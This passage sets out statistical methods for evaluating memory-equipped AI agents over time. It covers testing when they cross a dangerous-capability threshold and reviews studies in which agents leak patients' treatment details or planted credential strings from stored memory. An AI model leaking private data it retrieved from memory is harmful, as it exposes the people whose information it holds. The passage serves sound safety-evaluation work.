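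That calculation is possible only because testing continued after the pass. Gu and colleagues point out that sensitivity and specificity can't be estimated from the records alone if data collection ends at the first positive result. Both can be estimated if testing follows a fixed schedule, because a negative result after a positive one shows that one of the two is wrong. But the model assumes that the event is irreversible. If an agent can lose a capability, a fail at a later checkpoint may be correct, so retesting the same snapshot is more informative.

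Another solution is to use a much better test on a few runs. *An Augmented Likelihood Approach for the Discrete Proportional Hazards Model* (2021) combines repeated error-prone reports with one accurate diagnostic test for each person. An evaluator could have experts examine a random selection of snapshots, including some that failed the routine test, because examining only those that passed would reveal false alarms but not missed crossings.

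Both methods assume that the errors are independent once the true crossing time is known. Using the same ten test tasks every time is likely to break this assumption. If the agent has a note that resembles two of the tasks, the note will inflate its score in the same way at every later checkpoint and on every retest. Drawing fresh tasks of equal difficulty from a large pool reduces the problem.

Ignoring test error can severely bias estimates when events are rare. In one set of simulations by Gu and colleagues, 10% of the reference group had the event within eight years. A test that missed a quarter of events but never gave a false alarm barely affected the estimated effect of a risk factor. A test that caught every event but gave false alarms 25% of the time made the estimate 90% too small, and none of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value. *An Approximate Quasi-Likelihood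 Approach for Error-Prone Failure Time Outcomes and Exposures* (2020) also found that estimates are especially sensitive to the false-alarm rate when events are rare. These results concern comparisons between groups, such as agents with two different memory systems, so missed events can still bias an estimate of the crossing probability itself.

Test error matters at time zero too. In the diabetes study, Gu and colleagues estimated that 4% of the women who reported no diabetes at the start already had it. The problem is worse for agents, because runs that start from the same model and an empty memory are either all below the threshold or all above it. An agent with a true success rate of 80% fails a ten-task test with a pass mark of eight almost a third of the time, and the evaluator would then wait months for a crossing that had already happened. The test at time zero should therefore be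 much longer than the later ones.

### Testing a memory without changing it

Al-Tawaha and colleagues developed a useful procedure for repeated tests, the trigger-probe protocol, to find out whether harmless notes from earlier tasks lead to unsafe behaviour in later ones. For example, an AI assistant at a medical practice might retrieve one patient's treatment details when replying to another patient with the same disease.

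Simply counting violations over time doesn't answer the question. The researchers had an email agent work through 1,867 messages from one employee of Enron, the energy company, as the company approached collapse. Violations accumulated for an agent with memory, but also for one without, because the emails themselves were becoming more numerous and more sensitive. The protocol keeps the test questions constant so that only the memory changes:

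1. Reset the agent and its memory.
2. Replay the first *ℓ* interactions of a stream, so that the agent builds up a memory of them.
3. Freeze the memory so that the agent can read it but not add to it.
4. Give the agent a fixed set of test inputs, the probes.
5. Give the same probes to the same model with no memory.
6. Repeat with a larger *ℓ*.

A response counts as a memory-induced violation if it is unsafe, the response without memory is safe, and the unsafe content can be traced to something the agent retrieved. The violation rate at *ℓ* is the share of probes whose responses meet all three conditions.

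In the main experiments, the researchers placed checkpoints every 200 interactions and used 40 probes at each. They compared eight memory designs on Enron emails and two synthetic streams, one from a medical practice and one from a university registrar's office. On the synthetic streams, violation rates rose most steeply for designs that searched widely through old memories, reaching about 0.3 to 0.5. The rate for a design that favoured recent items stayed roughly flat, often between 0.1 and 0.2. Rates on the Enron emails were lower but showed the same pattern.

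The researchers then shuffled the interactions, first in blocks of 50 and then individually, to see whether the order mattered. The upward trend survived both shuffles, although the rate for one design, which organises its memories as a tree, dropped substantially under the individual shuffle. They concluded that the content of the memory was the main cause and that order mattered less.

A second experiment used coding assistants that keep their memory in text files. The researchers placed unique strings in files of passwords and other credentials, and recorded a violation whenever a string appeared in the agent's output, the files it wrote or its log. Violation rates rose with memory length in all seven combinations of model and platform. But with only 20 probes, each one changes the rate by 5 percentage points. GPT-5.4's rates of 0.10 on one platform and 0.30 on the other differ by four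 probes.

These rates measure safety violations, not the agent's capability, so none of them is a crossing probability. They also don't show how common violations would be in ordinary use. The researchers selected the harder probe set from inputs on which at least one memory design had already produced a violation. Rates on a randomly chosen set were lower but also trended upward.

The scoring probably inflates the rates for office assistants as well. A language model judged the responses. Human reviewers checked a sample of 855 pairs and confirmed only 81 of the 161 memory-induced violations the judge had reported. They found no violations that it had missed. Al-Tawaha and colleagues therefore treat the rates as upper bounds, and argue that the judge's errors can't have created the trend because they don't depend on the amount of memory. But by their own figures, the judge wrongly flagged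 4.5% of safe responses produced without memory and 16.5% of those produced with it, so its errors may also become more common as the memory grows. The credential experiment, which doesn't use a judge, is better evidence for the trend.

To adapt the protocol for dangerous capabilities, an evaluator would replace the probes with the capability test. The agent without memory is still useful, even though a crossing counts whatever caused it. Its weights and memory don't change, so its results should stay the same apart from chance. If it starts to pass more often, something else has changed, such as the tools or the test environment. Its pass rate also directly estimates how often an agent with the original capability passes by luck.

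### Why one history is not enough

A stream of 4,000 interactions with a checkpoint every 200 has 20 checkpoints, and running 40 probes at each gives 800 results. Because all 800 come from a single history, they could show in detail how one agent's memory developed and still reveal almost nothing about how many agents would cross the threshold.

An agent's results vary between runs even when it has no memory. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts by coding agents at a standard set of software repairs. The success rate differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. Some variation remained at temperature 0, the setting meant to make a model always choose its most likely next word. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the analysis by Bjarnason et al. implies that it takes about nine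 runs to detect a 2-point improvement and about 36 to detect a 1-point improvement.

A memory can turn these small accidents into lasting differences. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which a map website sometimes failed to load. When it did, the agent estimated the distance between two places with a formula for the shortest path over a sphere, and the answer was occasionally accepted as correct. The agent then saved this method, and the earlier in a run it did so, the more often it used the method later. Two identical agents could therefore develop different habits because a web page loaded for only one of them.

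The study tested two memory methods on 12 groups of web-browsing tasks, running each setting three times. Variation between runs was higher with memory than without it in 17 of the 24 cases, and more than 50% higher in 11 of those. On one group of 180 tasks, the gap between the best and worst runs grew from 4.4 points without memory to 7.8 with it. Three runs give only a rough estimate of variation, and the 24 cases aren't independent because both methods share the same baseline runs. Still, the increase is what we would expect if chance differences early in a run compound.

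Task order had a larger effect. The usual task order in one benchmark, WebArena, happens to run from easier to harder. In that order, the better of the two memory methods improved average success by 1.5 points, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.23). When the researchers shuffled the tasks, the same method reduced average success by 4.5 points.

This seems to conflict with the finding by Al-Tawaha and colleagues that order is secondary. The likely reason is that the two studies test different uses of memory. An agent can leak a patient's details as long as they are somewhere in its memory store. Getting better at a task depends on learning the right lessons, and an agent that meets hard tasks first may learn the wrong ones. Dangerous capability is probably closer to the second case, so evaluators should expect order to matter.

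Each run therefore needs its own stream of tasks, drawn and ordered as users would plausibly supply them. Feedback should also be realistic. Ye and colleagues gave the memory program the true outcome of each task, but a deployed agent may have only indirect evidence of success, such as a customer who stops complaining. A few streams that go from easy to hard would be a useful stress test, since a patient user could teach an agent this way. Their results should be reported separately from the estimate for ordinary use.

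Evaluators should also run some streams more than once with different random seeds, the numbers that set the model's random choices. If runs on the same stream nearly always have the same outcome, the tasks largely determine whether the agent crosses. If the outcomes often differ, chance events within the run matter more. For estimating the overall crossing probability, though, a new stream usually adds more information than another seed on an old one.

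### Runs that share a memory

Evaluators can save money on long runs by branching. For example, they could take one agent through 300 tasks, make ten copies of its memory, and continue each copy on a different stream. But the ten runs then belong to one lineage, meaning that they share a stretch of accumulated memory, so a decisive note written during the first 300 tasks would be in all ten.

The intra-lineage correlation, ρ, measures how strongly runs in a lineage resemble each other. Suppose 20% of all runs cross and ρ is 0.5. Once one run in a lineage has crossed, the probability that any other run in it crosses is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 60%. With equal-sized lineages of *m* runs, statisticians adjust for this with the design effect:

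design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent runs that would produce an equally precise estimate. For 60 runs branched from six memories, *m* is 10 and the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the estimate is about as precise as one from 11 independent runs. The table shows how this number changes when the 60 runs branch from more memories, with ρ still at 0.5.

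| Separate memories | Runs from each | Design effect | Equivalent independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 5.5 | 11 |
| 12 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| 20 | 3 | 2 | 30 |
| 30 | 2 | 1.5 | 40 |
| 60 | 1 | 1 | 60 |

Adding more branches to the same six memories hardly helps. With 100 runs from each, 600 runs would still be worth fewer than 12.

Branching may not even save money. If each run lasts 500 tasks and the copies separate after 300, the six shared histories take 1,800 tasks and the 60 branches take 12,000. The same 13,800 tasks would be enough for 27 separate runs, whereas the branches are equivalent to only 11. In this example, branching is worthwhile only if ρ is below about 0.13. A value that low is more plausible when the copies separate early, before the agent has learned much.

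The evaluator rarely knows ρ in advance and can't estimate it from crossings if no run crosses. The cautious choice is then to count lineages instead of runs, so that 60 runs from six memories count as six. Branching is still useful for finding out what might follow from a particular memory, such as one that has already brought an agent close to the threshold.

### What to fix before the first run

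An evaluator who sees the results first can nearly always find a rule that makes them look better. After three unexpected passes, for example, a second test may suddenly seem essential. The main decisions therefore belong in a dated plan, written before the first run starts. A constructed plan for the coding agent that maintains a small firm's software might look like this:

| Decision | Choice in the plan |
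|---|---|
| Pass rule | At least 28 successes in 40 fresh attempts on one snapshot; refusals reported separately |
| Clock | Tasks completed, with tokens, items written and dates also recorded |
| Number of lineages | 60, each with one run, its own task stream and an empty memory at the start |
| Checkpoint spacing | Every 50 tasks |
| Stopping rule | Every run continues to 500 tasks, whether or not it passes |

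The pass rule and the checkpoint spacing have to be chosen together, because each extra checkpoint adds another chance of a false pass. With the shorter test of 8 out of 10 and no retest, doubling the checkpoints from 10 to 20 would raise the probability of a false crossing from 43% to 68% for an agent with a 50% success rate. This plan needs 24,000 test attempts on top of 30,000 ordinary tasks. Testing every 100 tasks would halve the test attempts and leave fewer chances for a false pass, but it could miss a brief crossing. It would also place each crossing within a wider interval, a form of censoring that the analysis has to handle.

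The stopping rule should not depend on the results. If the evaluator ends the study as soon as 30 runs have finished without a crossing, the study will miss slow crossings. Continuing a run after the agent passes provides the later results needed to estimate test error and to see whether the capability lasts. If the capability is dangerous, the run must continue in a secure environment. The plan should specify when staff will shut down a run for safety and require them to record the reason and the last completed checkpoint, which the analysis will need.

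## Estimating the hazard interval by interval

Some runs stop early because the budget runs out, a server fails or staff shut them down. Evaluators then know that the agent had not crossed the threshold by its last checkpoint, but not whether it would have crossed later. Estimating the hazard one interval at a time lets them use the data up to that checkpoint without guessing what would have followed.

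In a hypothetical study, an evaluator starts 40 separate runs, each with an empty memory and its own stream of tasks, and tests each run after every 50 tasks.

| Tasks | At risk | Crossings | Stopped uncrossed after the test | Hazard | Not yet crossed | Crossed so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 40 | 0 | 2 | 0% | 1.000 | 0% |
| 51–100 | 38 | 1 | 3 | 2.6% | 0.974 | 2.6% |
| 101–150 | 34 | 2 | 4 | 5.9% | 0.916 | 8.4% |
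| 151–200 | 28 | 2 | 4 | 7.1% | 0.851 | 14.9% |
| 201–250 | 22 | 3 | 5 | 13.6% | 0.735 | 26.5% |
| 251–300 | 14 | 2 | 12 | 14.3% | 0.630 | 37.0% |

The runs at risk in an interval are those that had not crossed before it and took the test at its end. A run leaves the table when it crosses, even if the evaluator keeps it going. The hazard for each interval is the number of crossings divided by the number of runs at risk, so the hazard for the fifth interval is 3/22. Statisticians call this kind of table a life table, and *Describing Discrete-Time Event Occurrence Data* presents it as the basic tool for summarising when events occur.

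The survival function after 300 tasks is the product of the six probabilities of not crossing:

1 × 37/38 × 32/34 × 26/28 × 19/22 × 12/14 = 0.63

The estimated crossing probability is therefore 37%. Because every run in this study stops right after a test, the life table gives the same estimate as the Kaplan–Meier method.

### Two simpler percentages that are wrong

Ten of the 40 runs (25%) crossed. But that figure treats the 18 runs that stopped before 300 tasks as if they had finished without crossing. Two of those 18 had completed only 50 tasks.

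Leaving out those 18 runs gives 10 crossings among 22 runs, or 45%. This estimate is too high because it includes runs that crossed early but excludes equally short runs that didn't cross. The 18 runs completed a total of 61 intervals without a crossing, and the 45% estimate leaves out that evidence.

The life table assumes that a run that stops early would have faced the same later hazards as the runs that continued, an assumption that informative dropout would break. For example, a run that stopped at 200 tasks without crossing would have had a 26% chance of crossing by 300, since 1 − 0.630/0.851 = 0.26. Adding up these chances for all 18 runs that stopped early gives 4.8 expected crossings. With the 10 observed crossings, the total is 14.8 out of 40, or 37%.

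### How precise the estimate is

With only ten crossings, 37% is a rough figure. The usual calculation begins with Greenwood's formula, which adds up one term per interval, where *d* is the number of crossings and *n* the number at risk:

*V* = Σ *d*/(*n*(*n* − *d*)) = 0.0244

The log-log method then calculates the 95% limits for the survival function as

*S*^exp(±1.96 × √*V* / |ln *S*|)

Here √*V* is 0.156 and |ln *S*| is 0.462, so the two exponents are 1.94 and 0.516. Raising 0.63 to those powers gives 0.41 and 0.79, so the interval for the crossing probability runs from 21% to 59%. Unlike an interval made by adding and subtracting the same amount, this one can't go below 0% or above 100%.

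The calculation treats the 40 runs as independent. If they came from shared lineages with a design effect of 2, *V* would double and the interval would widen to 17–69%.

### One row for each run and interval

An analyst who wants to compare memory programs, or smooth out the jumps between hazards, needs a regression model. An ordinary logistic regression with one row per run would estimate only the probability that a run ever crossed, which is the mistake behind the 25% figure. Muthen and Masyn (2005) contrast logistic regression, which ignores when an event happens, with discrete-time survival analysis, which follows how the probability of the event develops over time.

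Each run gets one row for every interval in which it was at risk. For example, if run 7 crosses in the third interval, it gets three rows, and if run 12 stops after the second without crossing, it gets two.

| Run | Interval | Crossed in this interval? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 12 | 1 | 0 |
| 12 | 2 | 0 |

The 40 runs produce 40 + 38 + 34 + 28 + 22 + 14 = 176 rows, of which ten contain a 1. A logistic regression on these rows gives the correct survival estimates because it has the same likelihood as the survival model. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data for given values of the hazards.

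Run 7 avoided crossing twice and then crossed, so its probability is (1 − *h*(1)) × (1 − *h*(2)) × *h*(3). Run 12 contributes (1 − *h*(1)) × (1 − *h*(2)) and nothing more. Every row with a 0 therefore contributes a factor 1 − *h*, and every row with a 1 contributes a factor *h*. If *y* is the entry in the last column, the likelihood for the whole study is

*L* = Π *h*(*j*)^*y* × (1 − *h*(*j*))^(1 − *y*)

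with the product taken over all 176 rows. This is exactly the likelihood of 176 separate yes-or-no trials.

The third interval has 34 rows and two crossings, so its part of the likelihood is *h*² × (1 − *h*)³². The logarithm is 2 ln *h* + 32 ln(1 − *h*), and its slope is zero when 2/*h* = 32/(1 − *h*), or *h* = 2/34, which is the hazard in the life table. The same calculation works for the other intervals, so a regression with a separate term for each interval and no other terms reproduces the table.

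Rodríguez explains in *Discrete Time Models* that the method does not assume a run's rows are independent. Run 7, for example, has a third row only because it didn't cross in the second. Each row contributes a probability conditional on the run's earlier rows, and multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the run's whole history. Repeated rows from one run therefore need no correction, but several runs from one lineage still do.

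Rodríguez adds a rule for runs that stop between checkpoints. If a run stops after 130 tasks, nobody knows whether it would have passed the test at 150, so the run contributes rows only for the first two intervals.

Social scientists have worked this way for decades. Paul Allison's chapter on discrete-time methods for event histories appeared in 1982 (Statistical Horizons, *Articles by Paul Allison*). In *It's About Time*, Singer and Willett (1993) derived the maximum likelihood estimates and, using data on the careers of 3,941 special educators, showed how to obtain them with standard logistic regression software. More recently, *Reduction techniques for survival analysis* treats the method as a way to turn survival analysis into binary classification, so any program that predicts probabilities for yes-or-no outcomes can estimate the hazard. With ten crossings, though, an elaborate program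 has little data to learn from.

### Letting the hazard change with time

The model needs a baseline, which describes how the hazard changes from one interval to the next when nothing else differs. Giving each interval its own term assumes nothing about the baseline's shape, but uses six parameters for ten crossings. Another problem is that the first interval had no crossings, so its best-fitting log odds are minus infinity. Software will usually report a huge negative number with an even bigger standard error.

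*Extending the Discrete-Time Hazard Model* lists three situations in which Singer and Willett's 2003 textbook suggests considering a simpler model: many intervals, some intervals with hazards near zero, and some with few people at risk. The last two apply to the constructed study.

The simplest baseline is a constant hazard. Ten crossings in 176 rows give 5.7% per interval, and the crossing probability by 300 tasks is then

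1 − (1 − 0.0568)⁶ = 30%

This is seven points lower than the life-table estimate because the constant model doesn't capture the rise in the hazard. The first three intervals contain 112 of the 176 rows but only three of the ten crossings, so the pooled hazard mostly reflects the period when crossings were rare. At 150 tasks, the constant model's estimate is higher than the life table's, at 16% compared with 8%.

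A compromise is to let the log odds of crossing change along a straight line. For these data the best-fitting line, where *j* is the number of the interval, is

ln(*h*(*j*)/(1 − *h*(*j*))) = −4.84 + 0.564*j*

The odds of crossing rise by a factor of e^0.564, or 1.76, from each interval to the next, with a 95% interval from 1.14 to 2.72. The fitted hazards rise from 1.4% to 18.8%.

| Baseline | Parameters | Crossed by 150 tasks | Crossed by 300 tasks | 95% interval at 300 tasks |
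|---|---|---|---|---|
| One term per interval | 6 | 8% | 37% | 21% to 59% |
| Straight line in the log odds | 2 | 8% | 38% | 22% to 61% |
| Constant | 1 | 16% | 30% | 17% to 48% |

The straight line fits clearly better than the constant (*p* = 0.007 in a likelihood-ratio test), and the full model's four extra parameters barely improve the fit (*p* = 0.80). The constant model has the narrowest interval, but only because it rules out the change seen in the data.

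If the only aim is to estimate the crossing probability at 300 tasks, the life table is the better choice, because it requires fewer assumptions and the straight line is no more precise. The straight line is useful because it can handle the empty first interval and can include another variable. It also gives hazards for tasks 301 onwards, but using it that way is much riskier.

### What the coefficients mean

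Suppose half of the runs use a second memory program. The analyst adds a variable *x* that is 1 for those runs and 0 for the others:

ln(*h*/(1 − *h*)) = α(*j*) + β*x*

The left-hand side is the logit link, and exp(β) is an odds ratio. If β is 0.69, the second program doubles the odds of crossing in every interval. In the fourth interval the hazard under the first program is 1/14, so the odds are 1 to 13. Doubling them gives 2 to 13, which is a hazard of 13.3%.

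The alternative is the complementary log-log link:

ln(−ln(1 − *h*)) = α(*j*) + β*x*

Here exp(β) is a hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which runs cross the threshold in continuous time. Doubling the rate has the same effect as going through the interval twice. If the original hazard is 1/14, a run with double the rate avoids crossing with probability (13/14)², so its hazard is about 13.8%.

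The logit and complementary log-log links give similar answers when hazards are small. If the first program has the hazards in the life table, the second has a 58% chance of crossing by 300 tasks when β doubles the odds, and a 60% chance when β doubles the rate. The gap grows with the hazard. Doubling the odds raises a 40% hazard to 57%, while doubling the rate raises it to 64%.

Rodríguez derives the complementary log-log model for events that can happen at any moment but are recorded only by interval. This link is better justified here because an agent may become capable after any task, while the evaluator finds out at the next checkpoint. *Assessing robustness of hazard ratio estimates to outcome misclassification* applies it in the same situation, with people whom doctors assess for Alzheimer's disease at regular visits. The complementary log-log coefficient also keeps its meaning if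 the evaluator changes the checkpoint spacing, whereas the logit model's odds ratio for 50-task intervals generally differs from its odds ratio for 100-task intervals. Still, Rodríguez notes that analysts use the logit link much more often, probably because logistic regression is better known. A report should state which link the analysis uses, since readers could otherwise mistake an odds ratio for a ratio of probabilities.

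### A large study with the same model

The closest published use of this model on language-model agents is in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026). The paper adapts the Stanford marshmallow test of patience, in which a child can eat one sweet now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, an agent could claim a small reward and end the episode, or keep waiting for a larger one. The researchers ran 84,540 trajectories with eight language models, varying the character the agent had to play, whether it could see what other agents did, and whether it had to question itself before deciding.

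They treated the first claim as the event and fitted a logistic hazard model with one row per agent and step and a separate term for each step. The data contained more than 14,000 events, enough to estimate the extra parameters. Telling an agent to play a child rather than an adult multiplied its odds of claiming by 8.65. The probability rises by a smaller factor that depends on the baseline hazard, from 1% to 8% or from 30% to 79%, for example. Being able to see other agents made almost no difference (odds ratio 0.99 for isolated agents, *p* = 0.51).

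Overall, 6.2% of agents claimed at the first step, after which the risk was low. For some models, including Llama-3.1-8B, the risk rose again near the end. A success rate would not have shown this timing, and a constant hazard would not have fit either pattern.

Claiming a reward early is a choice, and it does not indicate whether an agent has acquired a dangerous capability. The agents also kept no notes between episodes. Only the way of arranging and analysing the data carries over to capability testing.

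Bogdanov and colleagues report that 82.4% of agents never claimed, and give a median time to claiming of 17 steps. The median survival time is the point at which half of the runs have had the event. Here the survival function never falls below 82%, so the median lies beyond the 20 steps, if it exists.

The 17-step median can't describe the 17.6% of agents who claimed either, although the paper's text applies it to them. The paper reports a restricted mean of 16.47 steps, which is the average wait when agents who never claimed are counted as lasting to the end. The steps run from 0 to 19, so the 82.4% who never claimed contribute 0.824 × 19 = 15.7 to that average. The 17.6% who did claim contribute the remaining 0.8, so they claimed at about step 4.6 on average. If half of them had waited until step 17 or later, their average would have been at least 8.5.

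An appendix to the paper labels the medians for its two social conditions (16.97 and 16.99) as means across cells, where a cell is one combination of model and condition. The researchers most likely calculated a median in each cell, counting agents that never claimed as lasting to the final step, and then averaged the results. Averaging across cells of unequal size might also explain why the paper gives the share of early claims as 17.6%, when 14,025 out of 84,540 is 16.6%. So a summary shouldn't give 17 as the typical time to an event. Likewise, 63% of runs in the constructed study have not crossed by 300 tasks, so the median crossing time should be reported as "more than 300 tasks".

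### Memory size and other things that change during a run

Some variables change during the run, such as the number of stored skills or the size of the memory, and each row can hold their values for its own interval. The analyst should use the value at the start of the interval, because a count taken at the end might include skills that the agent wrote after it crossed the threshold.

The resulting coefficient can help predict which runs are about to cross, but it's much harder to say what would happen if a developer deleted some of the skills. Suppose one memory program writes three notes per task and another writes one, and the first program's runs cross sooner only because they have more notes. A model with the program as its only variable will correctly show a higher hazard for the first. If the analyst adds the number of notes, the difference between the programs may disappear, even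 though the choice of program still matters because it affects the hazard through the notes. *Mechanisms and mediation in survival analysis* deals with this kind of intermediate step.

Adjusting for notes can also create a misleading difference. Among runs with 100 notes after 100 tasks, those using the three-note program have saved far fewer notes than it allows, perhaps because many of their tasks were too easy to teach them anything. Those using the one-note program have saved a note after every task. The two groups now differ in their tasks as well as their programs.

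Even when we aren't comparing programs, a run with unusually instructive tasks may both store more skills and become more capable for other reasons. We can test more clearly whether the stored skills themselves increase capability by copying a snapshot, deleting a random half of the skills from one copy, and testing both copies.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) studied a related problem in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, which measures how long language models stick to a correct answer under pressure. They took questions that nine models had answered correctly and sent up to eight follow-up messages such as "Are you sure?" The event was the first wrong answer, and the data covered 36,951 turns. That event is a loss of accuracy within one conversation, so it isn't a capability crossing either.

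The researchers measured how far each message differed in meaning from the previous one. A sudden change sharply raised the hazard, but cumulative change, the running total of these differences, appeared to lower it. They concluded that models adapt as a conversation shifts. Two kinds of survival model gave the same result, so they rejected the idea that it was a statistical artefact.

That agreement is weak evidence, because the same selection can affect both models. A conversation with a large running total has already survived the changes that make up the total. Fragile conversations fail and leave the data, so the remaining ones may look protected even without any adaptation. One of the two kinds of model used a single summary of the drift for each conversation. If that summary stopped at the first wrong answer, conversations that lasted longer would automatically have larger totals.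 The paper also reports that conversations in the top quarter for cumulative change failed early, at a median of 4.2 turns, which is hard to reconcile with protection unless the effect appears only after adjusting for sudden changes.

Memory size is also a running total. If runs with very large memories have a low hazard in the later intervals, this may be because the runs for which a large memory was dangerous have already crossed the threshold.

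Li and colleagues also found that the effect of a sudden change varied from turn to turn. An analyst can allow for this by letting a variable's coefficient differ between intervals, but ten crossings are far too few to estimate how an effect changes.

It is usually best to leave memory size out of a model used to estimate an overall crossing probability. A model that includes it can give the probability over 300 tasks only if the analyst also predicts how memory will grow in each run. The life table already averages over the growth in the test runs. Memory size is more useful for monitoring a deployed copy, when the analyst knows the current size.

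### When runs differ in ways nobody has measured

Runs with the same model, memory program and number of notes may still learn at different speeds. In a constructed example, half of all runs are fast learners with a constant hazard of 20% per interval, and the other half are slow learners with a constant hazard of 2% per interval.

| Interval | Fast learners among the runs at risk | Hazard for all runs at risk |
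|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 11.0% |
| 2 | 45% | 10.1% |
| 3 | 40% | 9.2% |
| 4 | 35% | 8.3% |
| 5 | 31% | 7.5% |
| 6 | 27% | 6.8% |

The overall hazard falls because fast learners cross the threshold and leave the group. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) describes this effect. The overall hazard can fall even when every run's hazard is rising. If a group starts with equal numbers of fast and slow learners, and in the next interval the fast learners' hazard rises from 30% to 32% and the slow learners' from 1% to 1.2%, the overall hazard drops from 15.5% to 14.0%.

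Bogdanov and colleagues observed the same kind of selection. In some of their conditions, agents could see how many of their peers had already claimed a reward. That number can only rise for any one agent, yet the average among agents still waiting sometimes fell. They explain that agents who had seen many peers claim were more likely to claim a reward themselves and leave the group.

A falling hazard is therefore not evidence that agents become safer with use. A developer who sees the hazard drop to 6.8% might relax monitoring of older copies, even though more than a quarter of them still have a hazard of 20%. In the 40-run study, the overall hazard rises. If those runs differ in how readily they cross the threshold, the hazard of a typical run probably rises faster than the overall hazard in the table.

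These hidden differences don't bias the estimated crossing probability, because the life table estimates the share of all runs that cross by 300 tasks, and a new copy drawn from the same mixture has that probability of crossing. But they do affect regression coefficients, which tend to move towards zero when the regression leaves out an important difference between runs.

*Multilevel Discrete-time Event History Analysis* (Steele, 2006) covers models that account for hidden differences (unobserved heterogeneity) by giving each individual or group its own random shift in the log odds. Muthen and Masyn instead allow for latent classes, unlabelled groups such as the fast and slow learners. A falling hazard could come from selection or from individual runs actually becoming less likely to cross. Because each run has only one first crossing, the crossing times alone can't separate the two without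 assumptions about the form of the differences. Repeated test scores would help, and so would several runs from each lineage, which show how strongly a shared memory affects the outcome. Ten crossings are too few to fit a model of this kind, so the analyst should report the life table without interpreting the shape of the hazard too closely.

### Working with few crossings

A rough rule is to have about ten events for each parameter in a regression. By that standard, the constructed study has enough events for one parameter, and the straight-line baseline already uses two. An analyst should choose any further variable before seeing the results and treat its coefficient as exploratory.

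Penalised likelihood makes estimates from small studies more stable by subtracting a penalty for extreme coefficients from the log-likelihood. David Firth's popular version, proposed in 1993, also gives a finite coefficient when an interval has no crossings. If the model has a separate term for each interval, this method is equivalent to adding half a crossing and half a non-crossing to each one. The estimated hazard in the first interval then becomes 0.5/41, or 1.2%, instead of zero.

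The penalty can distort the estimate when there are many parameters. Here it adds six half-crossings, or three crossings, to a total of only ten, which raises the estimated crossing probability from 37% to 43%. With the straight-line baseline, the same penalty raises it from 38% to 40%. In a safety analysis, overestimating this probability is less worrying than underestimating it, but the report should give the estimate with and without the penalty.

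The formulas for 95% intervals rely on approximations that work best with many events. The analyst can check them by simulation:

1. Choose a set of hazards, such as those from the fitted straight line, and treat them as true.
2. Simulate 40 runs with these hazards and with stops like those in the real study.
3. Calculate the 95% interval from the simulated data.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and count how often the interval contains the true crossing probability.

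If the count is well below 95%, the interval is too narrow or in the wrong place. The analyst should repeat the check with several sets of hazards, including low ones, because the fitted hazards may be wrong.

Suppose the true crossing probability is 5% and all 40 runs finish. The probability that none of them crosses is 0.95⁴⁰, or 13%. When none crosses, Greenwood's formula gives a variance of zero, and the usual interval built from it shrinks to the single value 0%, which misses the true 5%. The method's coverage therefore can't exceed 87%, even though the interval is meant to have 95% coverage.

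## Runs that end before crossing

The accuracy of the 37% estimate from the constructed 40-run study depends on what would have happened to the 18 runs that stopped before 300 tasks. The estimate is too low if staff stopped the runs that worried them, and too high if they stopped runs that were making no progress. The crossing times alone can't show which happened, so the analyst needs to know why each run stopped.

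### Four kinds of incomplete record

Censoring means that the evaluator knows only a range that contains the crossing time. With delayed entry, by contrast, the evaluator sees a run only because it had not crossed earlier. Each kind of record contributes a different term to the likelihood. In these terms, *S* is the survival function and *a*, *b* and *e* are checkpoints.

| Record | What the evaluator knows | Contribution to the likelihood |
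|---|---|---|
| Right censoring | The run had not crossed by *a*, then stopped | *S*(*a*) |
| Interval censoring | The run crossed after *a* and no later than *b* | *S*(*a*) − *S*(*b*) |
| Left censoring | The run had already crossed at its first test, at *b* | 1 − *S*(*b*) |
| Delayed entry | The run joined at *e* because it had not crossed by then | The usual contribution divided by *S*(*e*) |

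Most incomplete records in a planned study are right-censored, meaning that the run stopped before the event was observed. A common mistake is to treat the stopping time as the event time. Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Many Steps into One*, measured how long agents kept using stored answers after the facts behind them had changed. Under two rules that keep or drop a memory by counting its successes and failures, more than half of the outdated answers were still in use when the data ended. Counting those answers only up to that point gave averages of 363 and 366 uses. A Kaplan–Meier analysis that treated them as censored gave averages seven to eight times as long, even with each case capped at 10,000 uses. The event in that study was the removal of a bad memory, not the appearance of a dangerous capability, but the same mistake would distort a crossing time just as badly.

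Every crossing found at a checkpoint is interval-censored. When no test is missing, a crossing found at checkpoint *j* contributes *S*(*j* − 1) − *S*(*j*), which equals *S*(*j* − 1) × *h*(*j*), so the life table already handles it. Suppose instead that a run fails at 100 tasks, a server fault destroys the test at 150, and the run passes at 200. It contributes *S*(2) − *S*(4). If it fails at 200, the evaluator can't be certain it never crossed, because the capability could have appeared and disappeared between the tests at 100 and 200.

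Left censoring arises when evaluators test agents that are already in use. If a customer's copy is first tested after 150 tasks and passes, it crossed within the first three intervals and contributes 1 − *S*(3) to the likelihood. Dropping it because its crossing time is unknown would make the estimated probability of crossing too low.

Delayed entry is easy to overlook. Suppose 20 customers lend the evaluator agents that have each completed 200 tasks, and the developer has already withdrawn any that crossed. These 20 agents provide no information about the hazard in the first four intervals, because an agent that crossed then could not have joined the study. They should contribute rows only from the fifth interval on. If the analyst adds them to the 40-run study as though the evaluator had followed them from the start, the estimated crossing probability at 200 tasks falls from 14.9% to 9.3%,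 even though no one observed the new agents during those tasks. If the evaluator had received every customer's agent, including those that had crossed, there would be no selection, so the crossed agents would be left-censored and the others would contribute their full histories.

### Why the reason for stopping matters

The standard estimate assumes that runs that stopped would have had the same later hazard as runs with the same recorded characteristics that continued. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* describes how this assumption can fail in medicine. Patients whose treatment is working badly are the most likely to give up the drug, but they may transfer to another hospital and drop out of the data before they do.

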